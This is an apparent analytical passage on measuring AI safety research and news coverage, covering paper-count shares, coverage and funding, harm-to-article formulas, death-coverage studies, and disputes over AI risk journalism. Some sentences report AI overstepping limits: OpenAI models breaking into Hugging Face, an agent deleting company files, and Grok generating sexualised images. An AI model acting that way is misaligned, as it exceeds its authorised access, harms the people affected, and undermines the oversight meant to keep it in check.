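Research papers are easier to count than budgets. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS.

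| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

"Safety" here includes research into how models work internally, training them to behave as intended, and defending them against malicious inputs. The four-class codebook would count the last of these as security. The count leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Labelling errors could also distort the counts for the early years. If the model had wrongly labelled one in 1,000 of the other papers as safety in 2019, about three of that year's nine safety papers would have been mistakes. Errors like that are far too few to explain the growth since then.

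Other counts use broader definitions and different collections of papers, so a writer could choose figures that differ several-fold for almost the same years. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 12.5%, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. At the three conferences, safety papers made up 2.0% of the total from 2020 to 2024. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives a figure of about 2% for AI papers from 2017 to 2022, which it attributes to researchers at Georgetown University. The conference share for 2019 to 2022 was 0.7%.

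Safety's share of AI news doesn't seem to have risen with its share of conference papers. The OECD wrote in November 2026 that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news, while safety's share of conference papers had risen every year since 2021. The comparison is indirect, because incidents aren't the same as safety coverage.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of spending. A paper by one doctoral student counts as much as one that needed thousands of chips. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder on the researchers' list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 they could check had such a link, so most of the growth came from people outside the organisations that safety donors usually support.

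*A genealogy of AI safety*, which draws on 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, found that funding and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. If there is a similar delay between news coverage and funding, comparing the two in the same year could miss a real connection.

### Can news coverage bring in money?

Research on startups gives some support to the claim that coverage drives spending. *The role of media memorability in facilitating startups' access to venture capital* examined 197 British startups in micro- and nanotechnology that received funding between 1995 and 2004. It found that "media memorability", or how well media coverage makes relevant investors remember a company's name, had a significant influence on investment. The researchers argue that earlier work focused too narrowly on how much exposure a company got, so a count of articles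 may be the wrong measure even for startup funding.

Bayar and Kesici, in *The Impact of Social Media on Venture Capital Financing*, used Twitter data to study startups that already had venture capital. Activity and engagement on Twitter were related to how investors spread their payments over time, how they invested together, and how likely they were to sell their stakes successfully. Much of the publicity came from the startups' own accounts.

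Gies College of Business (2025) describes research in which startups became more rigid as media attention grew. Park, one of the researchers, says some visibility makes a startup look legitimate and helps it raise capital, but too much can trap the company in its existing plans.

All these comparisons have the same weakness. A promising startup may attract both reporters and investors, so its coverage and funding would rise together even if no investor read the news.

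Studies of share prices have dealt with this problem more convincingly. Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev described a front-page *New York Times* article from May 1998 about a possible cancer treatment being developed by the company EntreMed. EntreMed's shares closed at about $12 on the Friday before the article, then opened at $85 on the Monday and closed near $52. *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported the same discovery more than five months earlier, so the article's prominence, rather than new information, moved the price.

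In 2011, Joseph Engelberg and Christopher Parsons compared how investors in 19 American urban areas reacted to the same earnings announcements from large companies. Investors traded more when their local newspaper had covered the announcement, and the timing of their trades matched the timing of the coverage. Since every city had the same announcement, it alone could not explain the difference between them. However, the study measured only how much people traded and did not track whether the companies received any money.

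How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. Media coverage could plausibly help a small AI startup that few investors have heard of, but much of the money goes to companies that investors already know. OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion round together made up about 15% of the world's private AI investment in 2025. An investor putting in billions will ask for the company's accounts, so one more newspaper article is unlikely to make much difference. A listed company gets no cash from a higher share price unless it sells new shares.

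These studies also compare companies with one another, while a coverage ratio compares subjects. If publicity led investors to move a billion dollars from one AI startup to another, coverage would have affected funding, but the total spent on capabilities might not change.

The link between news coverage and funding may be even weaker for safety. Coefficient Giving, which provided more than 70% of the listed philanthropic money in 2025, usually finds projects through its own research. Coverage could still affect how much its donors give, or persuade new donors to start.

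An incident can also cause both coverage and spending. OpenAI introduced its monitoring system after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the break-in also made headlines. A researcher who looked only at the dates would see coverage rise before spending and might conclude that bad publicity had forced the company to act. Researchers could test this by comparing incidents of similar severity, some of which got little coverage because bigger news broke on the same day. If companies spent just as much on safety after the incidents that got little coverage, publicity was probably not the reason.

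## Does the ratio show whether AI risk is over-reported or under-reported?

The ratio cannot show by itself whether the news exaggerates or neglects the dangers of AI, because that requires comparing the coverage with the dangers themselves, and the ratio describes only the coverage. To say anything about the dangers, a researcher would also need to know how often a harm leads to an article.

### From a harm to an article

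The number of articles about harmful events is the product of four things:

articles = harmful events × chance that someone notices × chance that journalists find the event newsworthy × articles per reported event

Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful events in one year. The table compares that year with three versions of the next one. Outlets publish 500 capabilities articles in every case.

| | Year one | Better detection | More harm | More harm, worse detection |
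|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that someone notices | 10% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of being newsworthy | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Articles per reported event | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety and security articles | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Coverage ratio | 5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The ratio halves when either the amount of harm doubles or people notice twice as much of the same harm. In the last column, the amount of harm is double that in year one, but the ratio is the same.

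Some harms are much easier to notice than others. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company will find out, but the victim of a phone scam may never learn that the voice was synthetic. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 in the AI Incident Database involved an unknown AI developer. New capabilities seldom go unnoticed, because companies announce them. The ratio therefore compares events that companies publicise with events that others often have to discover.

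Journalists also don't report many harms they know about. Research on 135 million news articles from 466 outlets in 123 countries found that a disaster had to kill about 20 people before it drew global attention, according to the University of Warwick. If something similar held for AI, 100 separate deaths linked to chatbots could get less international coverage than one accident that killed 30 people. Simon Mylius, who classifies AI incidents, told Booth that losses of privacy and rights are "less obvious when an individual incident happens" but add up to significant harm.

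It isn't always clear what counts as one event, either. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early 2026, or about 160,000 a day. A database that merges all reports of the same event could record this as a single incident.

The formula gives zero for a danger that has not yet produced any events, however large the danger is. For example, COVID-19 had caused no deaths in 2018, and the number of articles about pandemics that year was a poor guide to the risk of one. News about such a danger has to come from warnings, tests and research, so the amount of news depends on who gives the warnings and how far they spread, as with the resignation in September 2026.

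### Coverage and causes of death

Researchers can make a much better comparison for causes of death, because governments count deaths independently of news coverage. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tallied the deaths from 41 causes that a local Oregon newspaper reported on every day of alternate months in 1975, a total of 184 days. The newspaper reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. It reported no deaths from diabetes, breast cancer or tuberculosis, but 36 from tornadoes, which may have been every tornado death in the country on those dates.

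In a 1979 companion study quoted in *Charting Death*, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic reported about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases. They wrote that the homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long as those about deaths from diseases and accidents.

The pattern has lasted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. It used a simple measure:

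representation = share of coverage ÷ share of deaths

A value of 1 means coverage is proportional to deaths. Heart disease and cancer together caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage, which gives a value of about 0.13. In the *New York Times*, the value was 43 for homicide and over 18,000 for terrorism. The three outlets differed much less from one another than from the death statistics, even though their politics differ widely.

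The terrorism figure is fragile because only 16 people died from terrorism in the United States that year, and another 16 deaths would have halved it. The two shares also cover different places. The published methodology (Acisu, 2025) explains that the article count included terrorism in conflicts, and 2023 was the year of Hamas's attack on Israel. Some of the *New York Times*'s apparent over-coverage of American terrorism was therefore coverage of deaths abroad. Other choices mattered less. Acisu counted only articles that mentioned a cause several times, which often cut the number by half or more, but the overall results were similar when single mentions counted too. They were also similar across more than 200 American news sources.

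*Death in the news* (Isch) also studied how coverage changed over time. It covered 14 risks and 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020, according to *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* (Gardiner and Allan). There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. A death from terrorism thus got about 11,600 times as many articles as a death from heart disease.

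Changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. This may partly be because deaths from chronic diseases change slowly, which leaves little new to report. But if AI coverage were as weakly related to AI's dangers, a fall in the coverage ratio would be hardly any evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

A high ratio doesn't show whether a risk gets too much coverage. Our World in Data would like the news to be less skewed but doesn't think it should match the death statistics, because a newspaper that constantly covered kidney failure would soon go out of business. There are better reasons for a mismatch. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so daily reports would be much the same, while readers may need to know about a new kind of attack. A newspaper might also reasonably give more space to dangers that are growing or that a law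 could prevent. Calling a risk "over-reported" requires both a count of the harm and a view about how much coverage that harm deserves.

### Why AI has no independent count

In the United States, officials assign every death a main cause from a standard international list, but they don't record every time an AI system hurts someone. Researchers who want a count usually use the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor, but both are built largely from news articles.

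Comparing news coverage with an incident count based on the news can be badly misleading. Suppose that AI causes 1,000 harms in each of two years, and that journalists report 100 of them in the first year and 200 in the second, writing five articles about each one. The number of articles per actual harm would double from 0.5 to 1. But a database that collected all of these reports would show 100 incidents and then 200, with five articles per incident in both years, so coverage would seem only to have kept pace with a doubling of harm.

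Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the database. Atherton still considers news one of the best public sources on AI's harms.

Changes in how the database collects reports add to the problem. Booth writes that reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. But *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection, not because there were fewer incidents. Any growth measured from that year is probably overstated, though nobody has published by how much. The same analysis found that reports about robots became much rarer after 2018 and suggested that journalists had shifted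 their attention, but the database can't show whether robots had also become safer.

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate unseen cases by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

If one list had 200 AI incidents, another had 150, and 60 appeared on both, the estimated total would be 500. This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two lists made from news both contain the famous incidents and miss the ones that no reporter heard about, so they overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low.

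Sources that don't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims or hospital records, would be better. The European Union's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, now require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, though Booth notes that only the most serious cases qualify. These reports could still help show whether the news covers severe failures more or less often than they occur, if the authorities publish the totals.

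Even a perfect count of harms would not reveal the right coverage ratio. Researchers can compare heart disease with terrorism because they can measure both in deaths. The coverage ratio compares harms with capabilities, and a wrongful arrest and a model that writes better code have no common unit. With a perfect count, a researcher could judge whether scams get too much attention relative to chatbot failures, but deciding whether there should be three or ten capabilities articles for each article on danger would still require a value judgement.

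### The dispute over balance

In 2023 the *Financial Times* published an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth about a race to build "God-like AI", which he thought could destroy the human race. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the essay as a success because it reportedly helped create the political will for a British government taskforce on AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, lists it among the frightening stories that outlets run to attract readers. Any codebook that treats warnings as safety coverage would count Hogarth's essay as one safety article, but whether there should have been more like it depends on whether he was right.

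AI risk could be under-reported or over-reported at the same coverage ratio, depending on how likely extinction is. Suppose, as a crude standard, that coverage should be proportional to expected deaths. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk, above 10% within a decade, is roughly 1% a year. With about 8 billion people alive, that comes to some 80 million expected deaths a year, more than currently occur from all causes combined. If he is right, extinction should be the main story in every newspaper. If the true chance were one in a billion a year, there would be eight expected deaths a year, and extinction should get less coverage than lightning.

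Commentators disagree mainly about this. The argument that coverage is too favorable to the industry depends least on estimates of extinction risk. Nielsen supports it with evidence such as the Reuters Institute's counts of British articles and sources. The Reuters Institute researchers also wrote that British coverage tended to build up an expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could solve almost any problem.

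Part of Nielsen's criticism would be fair however dangerous AI was, because reporters should check a company's claims even if they turn out to be true. But the conclusion that coverage is too positive also assumes that AI does less good or more harm than companies say. That assumption can go out of date, because AI systems have become far more capable since 2018 and a description that was hype then may be accurate now. The positive bias also isn't universal, since *Disappointment or hype?* found that leading American dailies were cautious.

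Weiss-Blatt argues that fear attracts readers. In the Freethink essay, she cites a British analysis from early 2023 in which only 13% of headlines about AI covered positive uses. She also quotes a *Guardian* writer whose article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. She adds that journalists rarely mention who funds the warnings. Three wealthy donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, funded much of the work on extinction risk, and the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for regulation, received over half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

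Weiss-Blatt's advice to report the funding is sound whatever the true risk is, and it applies equally to companies that say their products are safe. But the funding does not show that the warnings are false, since donors may fund work on a danger because it is real. Her claim that the press exaggerates depends on the premise that the warnings are weak, which she states openly. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) criticises a documentary for treating opposing views as equally valid when, in her opinion, the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side. A reader who thinks the evidence is mixed would consider the same documentary fair.

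The technology journalist Karl Bode starts from a similar premise in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), calling the claim that software could cause mass extinction completely unsubstantiated. Much of his argument is against the idea that software has become conscious. This misses part of what the warnings are about, because a system could be dangerous without being conscious. In one scenario that Weiss-Blatt describes and rejects, an AI with the goal of making diamonds kills everyone to use their atoms.

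Bode accepts that people could use AI to develop bioweapons or shut down an energy grid, and that automated hacking has entered a frightening new phase. Most coverage of these threats is security coverage. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, published ten days later, he argues that talk of doomsday helps companies overstate what their software can do and distracts from pollution, harm to workers and the collapse of regulation. He wants less of one kind of safety coverage and more news about subjects that mostly belong under "neither". If editors did as he asked, the coverage ratio would rise, and a naive reader of the chart would conclude that the press had become less interested in AI's harms.

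A study of nearly 70,000 headlines has the same difficulty. Rutgers University's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) describes public discussion as disproportionately fearful compared with AI's "factually documented capabilities and implications". That standard changes with every new model, and it leaves out anything that has not happened yet, which is what most warnings about extinction concern.

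*The Case for Journalism on AI* makes the opposite complaint. It assumes that AI may soon transform society and that the dangers deserve much more scrutiny than they get. It cites an estimate by a colleague of the author that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and about 100 part-time, not counting fellows of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The estimate dates from early 2025, and the numbers have probably grown. Good reporting can change what companies do. After Vox revealed restrictive agreements that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign, the company promptly changed them. The author works at the Tarbell Center, which trains and places AI journalists and so has an interest in the conclusion.

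One commenter objected to the post's criticism of outlets that dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing, arguing that scepticism about rapid progress was a valid opinion and that accurate journalism had to include it. The author agreed but replied that most articles either embraced companies' claims or dismissed everything, and that few gave the best arguments on each side.

If that is right, a ratio that looks reasonable could hide two failures. A newspaper that published 100 articles repeating companies' boasts and 100 repeating badly supported predictions of doom would have a ratio of 1 to 1, and Nielsen and Weiss-Blatt could both be right about its coverage.

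| Complaint about coverage | Premise about AI that it needs | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats the industry's claims | AI does less good or more harm than companies say | Independent tests regularly confirm the claims |
| It exaggerates doom | Extinction is very unlikely, or the arguments for it are poor | Failures of control become more frequent and severe as models improve |
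| Serious risks get too little journalism | AI may soon transform society, and its dangers are large | Progress stalls, or failures remain minor despite wide use |

None of the evidence in the last column comes from counting articles.

Some criticism of AI coverage does not assume anything about how large the risk is. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, from October 2026, objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it makes a failure sound like the machine's own choice and hides the people who designed the system. It reports that the Associated Press had just warned journalists against describing AI as if it were human and advised them to explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect. A newspaper could follow this advice in every article without changing its coverage ratio.

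### What readers conclude

Readers don't necessarily adopt the proportions they see in the news, but the errors people made in the 1978 study looked very much like the imbalance in the newspaper. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died from each cause every year. They concluded that people overestimated dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimated quiet ones, such as diabetes and asthma. The researchers also warned 30 students that publicity and vivid memories could mislead them. These students chose the more common of two causes of death no more accurately than 22 students who weren't warned.

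For decades, psychologists cited this as proof that unbalanced news produces unbalanced beliefs. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested the claim by reanalysing the original data along with two later datasets, one from Germany and one from Switzerland. He ranked causes of death separately by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates. For instance, if tornadoes ranked higher in media coverage than in actual deaths, the media over-represented them.

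All three datasets showed very strong evidence that the media over-represented dramatic causes. Only the 1978 data showed people reliably overestimating how often those causes kill, and the three datasets together favoured the conclusion that people had no such bias. People seemed to rely more on deaths among those they knew. The samples were small, with 74, 45 and 85 participants, and ranks can hide large errors in the estimates themselves. Technical University of Munich's *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024) quotes Pachur as saying that the results don't challenge the basic idea that the media can influence how people see risks.

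It's uncertain how far this applies to AI. Many people know someone who has received a wrong answer from a chatbot, and perhaps someone who has lost money to a cloned voice, so they can compare news about these harms with experience. They have no experience of human extinction, so they have little basis for judging that risk except what they read and how much they trust its sources.

Experiments with AI news show that it can raise concern, at least briefly. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to raise public awareness of such risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven articles and videos about AI, with 50 people per item. Before and after, participants named and ranked three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Depending on the item, about 30% to 52% gave AI more prominence afterwards. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from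 AI rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and their concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The observatory doesn't describe a control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. Participants who have just read about AI and extinction can also easily guess which answer the researchers expect. With 50 people per item, the best result, 52% for a video from *The Economist*, has a margin of error of about 14 points. The observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive than Fox News, which is plausible, but the differences between items could easily be due to chance.

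The same project found that the share of people who named AI before seeing any of the material rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The observatory calls this growth of 178%, but 12.3 is 178% of 6.9, so the increase is 78%. The observatory suggests that news about ChatGPT caused the increase. The timing fits, but people were also trying the chatbot themselves.

A stronger set of experiments tested the complaint that talk of doomsday makes people forget about present harms. Lennard (2026) made that complaint during the September surge in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had already published the experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes the three online experiments,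 which involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits.

The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present problems such as bias and job losses, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out. Participants only saw some headlines in a single study, so it doesn't test the effect of weeks of alarming news. It also can't show whether editors give present harms less space or whether politicians neglect them. Lennard's argument is partly about technology executives getting rich while the public debates the apocalypse, and a survey of readers'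 worries can't refute that.

These results can be reconciled because the AI experiments measured what people said shortly after reading something, while Pachur's data reflect beliefs that people had formed over many years. An article can alarm someone at first without changing how they rank risks a year later. The Existential Risk Observatory says that its study measured only short-term effects and recommends following people for longer.

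Opinion polls cover longer periods but make it hard to separate cause from effect. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. The news may have worried them, but people who live in dangerous places also have more reason to follow crime news. Likewise, if a poll found more Americans worried about AI after September 2026, the cause could be news coverage, posts on X, the incidents themselves or their own experience with new models.

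Public indifference to warnings about AI also would not show that the warnings were wrong, or that newspapers had published too many of them. In spring 2026, Weiss-Blatt wrote in her newsletter, *AI PANIC*, that stories of human extinction had "failed to resonate with the public". Even if this was accurate at the time, she wrote it before the September surge, so it doesn't show how people responded to that coverage.

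To measure the effect of AI coverage on readers, researchers could ask the same people about AI every month and record which outlets they follow. If the coverage ratio fell sharply in only some outlets, and only their readers became more worried, the coverage would be a likely cause. They should ask separately about job losses, fraud, loss of control and extinction, because a general question about "concern" would combine fears that respond to different news. They should also ask what people think AI can do, since capabilities coverage can frighten readers too.
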